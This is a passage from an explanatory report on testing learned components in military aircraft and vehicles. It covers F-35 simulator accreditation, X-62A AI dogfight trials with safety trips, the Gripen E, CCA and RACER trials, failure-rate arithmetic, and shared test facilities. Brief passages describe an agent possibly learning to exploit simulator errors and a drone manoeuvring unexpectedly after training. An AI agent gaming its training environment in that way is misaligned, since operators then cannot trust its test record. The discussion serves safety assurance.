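A monitor also needs a definition of danger that it can check in flight. Redman and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must be right 93% of the time. A monitor cannot check that requirement on a single image, because it would need the correct answer for comparison. It can check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from obstacles, if another sensor can detect them. Similarly, conventional software can stop the base-defence gun from firing outside a permitted sector, but it relies on the network to distinguish a hostile drone from a friendly helicopter inside that sector.

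The hardest cases are functions with no safe backup. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and an aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again. But an aircraft that is short of fuel, in fog, with no other landing guidance, has to land using the network's output. Manufacturers often want learned components because conventional software cannot perform the task, so it may not be able to provide a backup either. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. They can for height above terrain, but a monitor for recognising a runway that no other sensor can find would need much the same ability as the network.

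## Simulation and digital twins

No test team can repeatedly send an aircraft into fog, short of fuel, to see whether its neural network for landing fails. A computer can simulate that landing thousands of times overnight. The results are evidence about the real aircraft only if the simulation behaves as the aircraft does, and engineers need real flights to show that.

### Models, simulators and twins

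A digital model describes a type of system in software, for example the shape, engines and controls of one aircraft design. A simulator runs models of the aircraft and its surroundings over time, sometimes with people at the controls. A digital twin is a model of one particular aircraft, which engineers keep up to date with data from that aircraft.

In the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a US military simulator, pilots in mock cockpits fly the F-35 fighter against simulated enemies. Its aircraft model, "F-35 in a Box", represents every F-35 with the same software version, so it is not a digital twin, which would include the damage, worn parts and flying history of a single jet.

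Engineers use simulations and digital twins to produce training data, replace physical tests and track an individual aircraft's condition throughout its life. The simulation's accuracy matters most when it replaces a test, because a wrong result can go directly into the safety case. A poor training image does less harm if engineers later test the network on real images.

### Checking a simulation against reality

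Suppose the runway finder's manufacturer has a simulator that draws the view from the nose camera. Verification checks that the simulator does what its designers intended, such as drawing a 45-metre-wide runway at the right size. Validation compares the simulator with reality. Engineers fly real approaches, enter the recorded position, light and weather into the simulator, and compare the network's output on the real and simulated images. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the simulation for a stated purpose, because a simulator that is good enough for daylight approaches might be useless for haze.

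US Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.61 (2024) sets the department's general policy on simulation. A more detailed DoD manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations that stand in for live tests, including digital twins. The agency that runs a system's operational tests also accredits the simulation for them, and it must state at the start how much uncertainty it will accept. The developers list the quantities they will compare, the conditions they will vary, and any important conditions they will leave out. They may not validate a model with data they used to create, fit or train it.

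The manual tells programmes to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation. Where there are no live data, engineers can sometimes rely on a physical law or validate the model part by part, but the lack of data may rule out accreditation for those conditions. Engineers must report both random error, which shrinks with more samples, and systematic error, which does not.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) applies to the agency's own work. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the standard has 43 requirements and grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4. For validation, 0 means insufficient evidence, and 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operating range. A combat simulator can hardly reach 4, because testers can't fire live missiles at a piloted aircraft to collect the data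 for comparison.

### What millions of simulated flights can show

Suppose a drone maker simulates three million flights without a failure. By the zero-failure rule, the simulated failure rate is below about one in a million. The maker also flies 150 real flights and repeats each one in the simulator, and the simulated outcome matches the real one every time.

When a real flight fails, either the simulation of that flight fails too, or simulation and reality disagree. Therefore

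real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + P(simulation and reality disagree)

With no disagreement in 150 validation flights, the last term could be as high as 3/150, or 2%. This puts the limit on the real failure rate at about 2.0001%. Another 300 million simulated flights would change only the final digits. Reaching a limit of 10<sup>-5</sup> would take more than 300,000 validation flights.

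The 150 real flights would have given the same 2% limit without any simulator, since none of them failed. Even that figure depends on several assumptions:

- The validation flights are independent, and their conditions occur about as often as they will in service.
- The simulated flights have the same mix of conditions.
- Engineers recorded each real flight well enough to reproduce it.
- Nobody used the 150 flights to tune the simulator.
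- The drone and its software have not changed since.

Simulation engineers can object that they compare more than success and failure. If the simulator predicted the drone's height within 2 metres on all 150 flights, and no simulated flight came within 20 metres of the ground, a crash would need an error at least ten times as large as any they measured. This is a good argument for the motion of a drone, because its path changes smoothly with wind and weight, and a tenfold jump in error would be surprising within the tested conditions. The argument is much weaker for a vision network, because a slightly wrong shadow or texture in the simulated image may make the network find a runway that it would miss in reality.

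Engineers can use simulation to look for faults without first showing that the simulator matches reality. If the drone crashes into a hillside in one simulated flight out of three million, they can investigate that case and check it on the real drone at a safe height.

### Certification by analysis

Civil regulators sometimes accept a calculation or simulation in place of a physical test, a practice engineers call certification by analysis. Passenger seats are an established example. Under the FAA's rule 25.562, a seat holding a crash dummy must withstand a forward impact in which the speed changes by at least 44 feet per second (about 48 km/h) and the deceleration peaks at 16 g or more. If the dummy's head hits something, a standard head-injury score may not exceed 1,000. The manufacturer can run the test or submit a "rational analysis" based on tests of a similar type of seat.

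The word "similar" keeps the simulation close to the data that support it. A manufacturer can simulate a seat with a moved armrest but has to crash-test a new kind of seat. Similarity is harder to judge for neural networks, because a retrained network can have the same design and nearly the same test score as before but fail on different images than it did before.

### Why the F-35's testers needed a simulator

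The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had to judge whether the F-35 could survive and win against a modern enemy. It could not determine this from real flights on test ranges. DOT&E (2024) reviewed both real and simulated trials in a classified report. A heavily redacted version is public because the Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act (POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*).

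| | Open-air trials | JSE trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mission trials | 89 | 64 |
| Missiles in air combat | Computer models | Computer models |
| F-35 radar and electronic-warfare equipment | Real | Computer models |
| Strongest planned force of enemy fighters | Absent | Present |
| Aircraft breakdowns | Real | None |

The open-air trials were partly simulations. Because nobody could fire real missiles at the pilots, a program fed simulated missile warnings into the F-35's displays. The program tracked the simulated missiles perfectly, and could show a radar track even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that these warnings were very probably much better than pilots would get in combat, and that they sometimes biased the results in the F-35's favour. DOT&E could not measure this bias without live missiles.

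Real aircraft also broke down, and in 13 of the 20 trials that combined attacks on air defences with attacks on ground targets, the test team could not fly the planned groups of four identical F-35s. In the trials against enemy aircraft, the opponents included a latest-generation fighter only once.

### Delays and accreditation

The main open-air trials began in December 2018 and the last missile test took place in June 2021, but the JSE was still not ready. In 2022, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported that the JSE trials were expected to finish at the end of August 2023, but that this date was at risk because the team might find more faults. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* reported that disputes over intellectual property and software licences had added to the delay. Meanwhile the factory kept building aircraft, and had produced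 628 for the US services by the end of September 2023.

To validate the JSE's models, the team compared them with the measured performance of F-35 systems in the open-air trials and in earlier flight and ground tests. The simulator therefore depended on the flights it was meant to supplement, and DOT&E wrote that the JSE testing would not have been credible without them. The redactions hide how closely the models matched the measurements.

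On 14 August 2023, DOT&E allowed the team to count practice runs as scored trials, subject to later validation. The programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September. The verification and validation report is dated 7 September, although that may only be when officials signed the final version. DOT&E approved the scored trials on 8 September, and the team finished them on 21 September, as Defense News' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023) reported.

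The JSE had 65 known deficiencies when these trials began, some of them in the F-35 model. DOT&E's annual review for 2023, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, reports that the office examined the team's planned workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. The 64 trials consisted of 31 combined attack missions, 11 defences against enemy aircraft and 22 defences against cruise missiles. They made up the final 42% of the required mission trials (DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*).

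### What the trials established

DOT&E found the JSE's mission results more credible than those from the open-air ranges, mainly because the simulated enemy was more realistic. However, the models are not detailed enough to predict how a radar or jammer will perform once installed in the aircraft, which only flights can establish. The team had validated the JSE for a fairly narrow set of threats, and DOT&E warned against extending the results to more advanced ones. The cruise-missile trials had such serious limitations that the team could not assess that mission from start to finish.

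The JSE results also apply only to a formation of fully working aircraft, which a commander could struggle to assemble because real aircraft sometimes have to wait for spare parts. In the year to September 2023, the US F-35 fleet was available for at least one kind of mission 51% of the time, and only 30% of aircraft could perform all their missions.

In April 2024 the office's director told Congress that the testing as a whole had been adequate to evaluate the aircraft (Schmidt (2024)). The Pentagon had approved full-rate production the month before. This judgement covers one configuration. The JSE modelled the software the F-35 used when the main open-air trials began in 2018, and DOT&E accepted this because later versions had added little by the time of the trials.

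The JSE has since grown into a joint Air Force and Navy enterprise for testing and training, with more sites and models of other aircraft. Operational testing of newer F-35 software has been delayed. Engineers began installing the next aircraft model in August 2024, and DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* that year projected accreditation in fiscal year 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* projected it for early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The programme plans to fund only two more aircraft models after that one, but DOT&E wants one for every software release.

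The second accreditation will come at least three years after the first, even though the simulator already existed. An army that retrains its drone detector every few weeks could not wait that long for each version. It would need a simulator that runs the detector's own software unchanged, so that only the simulated world needs validation. Even then, a new version might react to details in the simulated images that the old one ignored, so engineers would have to repeat at least part of the comparison with real images.

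### Tracking one aircraft

A structural digital twin estimates how much life is left in a particular airframe. Sensors record the loads on every flight, and the model adds up the damage they cause. The estimate is very sensitive to errors in the stress. Suppose a crack's growth rate rises with the fourth power of the stress, which is realistic for many metals. If the model underestimates the stress by a factor of 1.1, the crack grows 1.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.46, times as fast as predicted. A part with 3,000 predicted flights left would last only about 2,050. Inspectors can correct the model by measuring the crack, but inspections have to be frequent enough to allow for an error of this size.

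The F-35's logistics system performs some functions of a digital twin. It tracks the remaining life of critical parts and estimates each aircraft's visibility to radar from the surface damage that maintainers have recorded, so the estimate cannot account for unrecorded damage. DOT&E found inconsistent, inaccurate and missing data throughout the system, including in the records of remaining life.

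In-flight measurements would show whether the radar estimates are right. The test team flew 32 missions to make them during the original operational tests. DOT&E considers such measurements necessary for judging how the aircraft's stealth holds up over time, but reported that none of the services had made any more by late 2025. The programme planned to field ground equipment in 2026 that would make it possible to measure ordinary fleet aircraft.

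### Training on synthetic images

A simulator can label its own runway images, because it computes exactly where the runway appears in each one. It can also show the runway from positions that would be too dangerous to fly. However, a neural network trained on these images may learn features of the simulated images that real runways lack.

Studies of robots and cars show that training on synthetic images can work. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave simulated objects random colours and textures instead of realistic ones, so that a real scene would look like one more variation. Their network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2017) trained a car detector on images from a video game and tested it on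 real street photographs. With 10,000 game images it did worse than the same detector design trained on about 3,000 real photographs, but with 50,000 it did better. The real training photographs came from different cameras and cities than the test photographs, so the detector trained on them also faced a change of conditions.

Neither result gives an error rate that an aircraft manufacturer could use, and there is less evidence from aviation. Daedalean mixed its synthetic images with far more real ones, so its results are weak evidence of how well synthetic images work alone. The Runway Sign Classifier's published score combines results on simulated images and a few real ones, and such a score can be much higher than the score on real images alone. For example, if a network finds every sign in 150 simulated images but misses 5 of the signs in 50 real ones, with one sign per image, it scores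 97.5% overall and 90% on the real images.

Engineers can reduce the gap by adding some real images to the training data or by varying the simulated ones more widely. They still need a separate test set containing only real images. The size of that set determines how precisely they can estimate the error rate, whether or not they use a simulator.

### Learned models inside the simulation

A detailed simulation of airflow or radar can take hours to run, so engineers sometimes train a fast model, called an emulator, to imitate it. DoD allows emulators for exploring a simulation's results across many conditions. They add a term to the earlier limit:

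real failure rate ≤ emulator's failure rate + P(emulator and simulator disagree) + P(simulator and reality disagree)

Engineers can make the error between the emulator and the simulator small by running both on the same cases, which needs only computing time. Only real flights can reduce the error between the simulator and reality.

A twin that learns from every flight is also harder to validate, because a model should not be validated on its own training data. Engineers can have the twin predict each flight beforehand, compare the prediction with the result, and only then use the data to update the twin. Each comparison tests the version from before the update, so if updates are large, a long record of good predictions is weaker evidence about the current version than it seems.

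The DoD manual has no separate procedure for learned models. NASA (2025), a handbook to NASA's standard, adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

The most serious risk arises when the simulation and the component under test were trained on the same data. If engineers train an image generator and the runway finder on the same photographs, and none of them shows a wet runway, the runway finder can do well in every simulated landing and still fail on a real wet runway. Engineers could find the gap by validating the generator against photographs of airports and weather conditions missing from the training data.

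## Flight and field trials of aircraft and robots

Trials expose a learned component to real sensors, delays and weather that its simulator did not include. Since 2022, trained agents have flown fighter jets and driven off-road vehicles in military trials. These trials are far too small to show that the failure rate is low, but they are useful for finding faults in simulators and safeguards.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

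DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Developers trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one such agent, which switched between several trained policies, each specialised for a different part of a dogfight. In August 2020, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

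Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real jet. Developers added such rules before the first flights.

The programme had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but it went straight to the X-62A, the modified F-16, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flights that month, which ACE shared with an AFRL programme on longer-range combat. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the team had no major problems but saw "some differences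 compared to simulation-based results".

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then let the agent attack, and finally flew the jets nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the gap in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who took half a second to react would have used almost half that time, so safety also depended on the agent's behaviour and on the pilot of the other jet.

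### Safety trips and overnight changes

The X-62A uses a form of the simplex design. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, who can also disconnect the agent at any time. The Air Current reports that engineers proved the trip system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the AI flights.

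Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the school rated every flight "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That rating covers the aircraft with its protection in place, but Gray called the agents themselves "completely unproven robots".

The trips allowed engineers to swap one agent for another in minutes, and AFRL to revise its agents and fly them again within hours. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the next morning. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

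### What the 2022 and 2023 flights measured

According to official accounts, there were 21 flights in total between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, which would make the total higher.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the flights tested whether the agents followed rules such as staying within the aircraft's flight limits, avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and firing (in simulation) only with a clear line of fire. The X-62A never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Safety pilots did not have to use their switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control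 in the preparatory flights either.

Kohler's official account omits how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. That number would be more informative about the agents than the absence of accidents, because it would include mistakes that the protection caught.

Officials kept the results of the dogfights secret. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but outsiders can't judge how impressive that is without knowing how the test was structured. In April 2024, the Test Pilot School's commandant said there was still no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

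### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, lists what the X-62A's tests had left out, including real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Test Pilot School added a real sensor in April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet and fed the jet's position to an agent, which steered the X-62A to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights but not the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. In a parallel project, the school tested another company's agent and rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users (Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

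Another project, Have Remy, taught an agent to evade missiles. The Aviationist (2026) describes a cycle in which Lockheed Martin trained the agent on billions of simulated missions, student test pilots flew it through more than 100 test points, and engineers tested updates within hours. The students also helped assess monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation.

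In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 with an add-on kit. The jet's core software is unchanged, and the pilot can turn the agent on and off with a switch. The kit makes it possible to test agents on many more aircraft, but the X-62A's long record with its safety trips is not evidence about the new kit.

### The Gripen E and Centaur

The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot on board. According to Saab's press release, published by Joint Forces News as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur controlled the jet during complex long-range combat manoeuvres and signalled when the pilot should fire.

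On the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D flown by a human pilot. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data and that the weapons were simulated. The Gripen E therefore combined an agent with real sensor data almost a year before HAVE HEAT.

Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says that the first two tests were in a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands on the third. Saab's release describes three real flights and is probably right, since it is closer to the source. The difference matters for safety because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse a bad one, while a pilot who has handed over control has to notice the mistake and take over.

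### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is testing uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025.

Each aircraft has two kinds of software. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and on course, and requires data on physical properties such as weight and balance. Mission software sets where the aircraft should go and what tactics to use, and is more likely to include learned components.

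On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics paused flights and investigated. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force, and resumed flights on 21 May.

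Nothing in this explanation points to a learned component. A partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), had already classed the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. Anyone who used such entries to compare the safety of learned and conventional software would have wrongly counted this crash against learned software. General Atomics gives the cause in a single sentence, so outsiders cannot tell why ground tests missed the error.

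The prototypes have since taken on harder tasks:

- In October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).
- In November, Shield AI's Hivemind mission software flew several of the aircraft in formation and carried out long-range combat tactics (Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).
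- A YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

The missile launch tested whether the aircraft could release a weapon safely from its internal bay. It could not test whether the mission software would pick the right target, because there was no real target in the air.

### RACER's off-road vehicles

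DARPA's RACER programme tested self-driving ground vehicles on rough terrain. Off-road driving software has no lanes or kerbs to follow, and it has to detect whether tall grass hides a rock or a ditch.

In the third experiment, at Fort Irwin in March 2023, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs with a fleet of 12 two-ton vehicles. Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Conducts Third Test of Off-Road Unmanned Vehicle* reports that some runs were the programme's first with nobody on board, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. HSToday reports that the fleet covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours and reached about 25 miles per hour. The average speed was therefore 10 miles per hour. Runs averaged at most 4.5 miles on courses of about four to 11 miles, so most must have been near the short end of that range.

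The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said that the teams had also reduced "any interaction with the vehicle", but this statement gives no count of interventions. Any count would depend on how the team defines an intervention. Suppose a vehicle stops ten times in 246 miles because it cannot find a way round a ditch, and each time an operator suggests a route. The team could report an intervention about every 25 miles, or none if it calls these safe stops. The speed and terrain also need to be reported with the count, because a vehicle can reduce its interventions by driving more slowly.

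For the fourth experiment, teams moved their software to a 12-ton tracked vehicle. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) presents this as evidence that the software can adapt to other vehicles. The experiment shows that the move is possible, but a heavy vehicle that steers with its tracks turns and stops differently, so the 246 miles driven in the lighter vehicles are weak evidence of how often it will hit something.

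DARPA announced in January 2026 that it had finished testing its RACER autonomous vehicles. In demonstrations with the Army and Marine Corps, the vehicles had driven off-road without satellite navigation or pre-mapped routes (Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026)).

### What the numbers support

Even if all 21 of the X-62A's flights were free of failure, the true failure rate could be quite high. For so few trials, the exact form of the zero-failure rule is more accurate than 3/n:

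p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/21</sup> ≈ 0.13

The flights therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 13% per flight. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each flew once a day could have 13 failures a day and still be consistent with this record. The table does the same calculation for the other trials, assuming that each had no failures:

| Trial | Size | Failure rates up to this remain possible |
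|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022 to 2023 | 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| X-62A, Have Remy | 100 test points | 3% per test point |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT | 27 intercepts | 11% per intercept |
| Gripen E with Centaur | 3 flights | 63% per flight |
| RACER, third experiment | 55 runs | 5% per run |

These limits are optimistic because they assume that every flight or run was an independent test of the same system in conditions like those of real use. Agents from several developers flew the X-62A, and engineers retrained them between flights. If a version flew only once, its successful flight rules out only failure rates above 95%.

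The limits also apply to the whole system, including the safety trips and the pilot. If an agent made a dangerous mistake on five of 21 flights and the trips caught all five, the aircraft's record would still be perfect, even though the agent had failed on about a quarter of its flights.

### Finding faults in simulators and safeguards

A single flight can reveal a fault in a simulator. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone trained to fly at a target. The simulator ended every engagement when the drone reached the target. In real flight the drone kept flying, and in three of six engagements with a stationary virtual target, it then manoeuvred aggressively to bring the target back into view. More simulated engagements would not have revealed this behaviour, because each would have ended before it could occur.

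The study also found that the drone's data link supplied only 10 to 20 updates a second in early flights, whereas the researchers had trained the controller on 40 to 50. In eight later engagements with a moving virtual target, the controller performed well overall.

Trials can also test the safeguards, provided that someone tries to defeat them. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, and had a human pilot deliberately fly at the limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), they explain that the filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately. It then calculates h, the smallest safety margin along that path, and mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

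command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turn command

λ = e<sup>−βh</sup>

Far from any limit, the margin h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has control. As h falls to 0 at the limit, λ rises to 1 and control passes to the filter. The constant β sets how quickly this happens. For example, if λ is 0.5 at a margin of 200 metres, it is 0.25 at 400 metres.

The researchers report success on all 14 test points, flown over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of restricted airspace. But the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and on some tests it lost speed rapidly, which the filter had no rule to prevent. All three problems came from interactions between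 the filter, the pilot and the aircraft. An AI agent might push against the limits in ways this pilot didn't try.

Some safeguards are hard to test in flight at all. The Air Force first flew learned agents on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. Without a pilot on board, the team relied on limits on the agent's commands, an automatic cut-off and a remote pilot. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe a hazard analysis that found a weakness in each:

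- The command limits restricted the size of each command but not dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- The team could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the cut-off acted, so the only way to test it was to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

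The design was already settled, so the team had to make up for some of these weaknesses with test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design and making the cut-off adjustable. For example, a team could then set it to act at 10,000 feet and test it with plenty of height to spare.

### What evidence survives retraining

When engineers retrain an agent overnight, they have to decide which of the previous day's evidence is still valid. That depends on how much the evidence relied on the agent's behaviour.

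When an agent is updated, evidence about the safeguards is the most likely to remain valid. Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time", so their findings apply equally to its successor. The X-62A's safety trips likewise respond to the state of the aircraft, whatever software is flying it. AFRL says this is why it could fly updated agents within hours without airworthiness problems. However, the evidence may not cover a new agent, which might approach a limit faster, or from a more awkward position, than anyone has tested.

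Comparisons between flight and simulation remain partly useful after an agent is retrained. If engineers have found that the simulator predicts the X-62A's turns accurately, it will still do so. But the new agent may fly manoeuvres for which there are no comparisons, and it may have learned to exploit simulator errors that its predecessor never encountered. Engineers would have more reason to trust the new agent's simulated results if monitoring software like that in Have Remy showed that it flies as it did in simulation.

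Evidence of how often the agent itself makes mistakes carries over least well to a new version. Twenty good flights by one version do not show that the next will fly well, even if their weights differ only slightly. Engineers can feed the recorded flights to the new version, look for situations in which its commands differ from the old version's, and fly those situations again. This does not reveal changes in behaviour in situations that neither version has met.

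Strong safeguards can make it safe to test a new agent on an aircraft every day, even though there is little evidence about each agent. This is sensible for research, but it becomes a problem when an air force wants to remove the safety pilot or send the agent into combat, because the safety case then needs evidence about the version that will fly.

Some systems may change their own models during a single mission. In RACER's last experiment, the teams tested software that adapts to unfamiliar terrain (Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*). If such software changes its model as it drives, engineers would have to show that both the original model and the method of adaptation are safe.

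## Shared test facilities

In most of these trials, the organisation that paid for the learned component also chose the test conditions and decided what to publish. A shared test facility can give others a say in both decisions. It is an aircraft, test range, laboratory, dataset or software package that armed forces, regulators, companies or universities use jointly. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called for common testbeds and test ranges, and noted that testers lacked common metrics for judging whether an AI system would perform as intended.

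### What sharing adds

Shared test facilities can give a university that trains an agent to fly access to equipment it could not afford, such as a fighter jet. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center (TRMC) also links distant ranges and simulators so that one test can use several of them. TRMC's *JMETC 101* (2023) presents this as a way to make test environments cheaper and reusable.

Outside testers also have less reason than the developer to choose easy conditions, and a certifier who attends early trials can point out missing evidence before it becomes harder to collect. Bringing specialists together can reveal dangers that no single field covers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical parts are reliable and a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses.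 Neither notices that a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

Shared test data make results easier to compare. Suppose two companies each test a drone detector on 2,000 images of their own, and one misses 5% of drones while the other misses 4%. The uncertainty in the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the results don't establish which detector is better, and one company may have had easier images. Now suppose both companies use the same 2,000 images. The first detector misses 100 and the second misses 80, including 75 that both miss. Only the first detector misses another 25, and only the second misses another five. If the detectors were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about once in 3,000 tests.

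### The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software tools run by the CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), JATIC tests AI models on their own, starting with models that classify images or detect objects in them. The office chose this stage because the same tools then work for many missions. Companies and universities write the tools, which include:

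| Tool | Use | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset analysis library | Measures how similar datasets are and whether they have drifted | ARiA |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alters images as a real sensor might, to see whether the model still works | Kitware |
| Armory | Tests models against deliberate attacks | Two Six |
| XAI Toolkit | Highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model | Kitware |
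| Terminus | Splits data into training, validation and test sets without favouring any subgroup | MORSE Corp |
| RealLabel | Uses a model's outputs to find probable labelling mistakes | MORSE Corp |

These tools would suit the base-defence gun's drone detector, but testers could still misuse them. If reviewers use RealLabel to check only the labels that the detector disagrees with, they will correct the mistakes that lower its score and leave the ones that raise it. JATIC also cannot show whether the gun's operator would notice a wrong label from the detector in time, because that depends on the whole system.

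Developers need an email address from the US military, the government or certain federally funded or university-affiliated research centres to access the full set. Others can use the open-source parts, which include both of Kitware's toolkits, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*.

It is hard to tell how widely testers use JATIC in 2026. CDAO's undated resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, lists it as available. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief, which CDAO (2025) said would speed up AI adoption. The tools are partly public, but there seem to be no published results from using them on a named weapon or aircraft.

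### The VENOM F-16s

VENOM is the joint US Air Force and DARPA programme behind the add-on kit that let an AI agent fly a standard F-16 in July 2026, though the pilot still handles take-off. The programme has six modified jets, all at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (Stars and Stripes, 2026). *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) describes months of ground tests, followed in June by flights to check that the modified aircraft were safe before an agent took control.

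DARPA's next air-combat programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the jets to test several agents, and later several aircraft at once, in combat beyond visual range. Access appears to be through these government programmes, and neither DARPA nor King mentions a way for other companies to book a flight. Their announcements also omit how many flights agents have made and how often pilots had to take over.

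Test flights on a shared aircraft provide evidence about the aircraft much faster than about any one agent. Suppose ten agents each make 30 flights, and neither the agents nor the equipment connecting them to the aircraft fails. The equipment then has 300 flights without a failure, which rule out failure rates above about 1% per flight, while each agent has only 30, which rule out rates above about 10%. The next developer can rely on the tested equipment if it hasn't changed, but has to collect new evidence for its own agent.

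The people who run VENOM are not fully independent of the people who build agents. Its deputy manager is also deputy manager of AIR and directs AI development in the autonomy team at AFRL, which has its own agents. This overlap helps engineers fix problems quickly, but an air force choosing between AFRL's agent and a company's would need someone else to judge the results.

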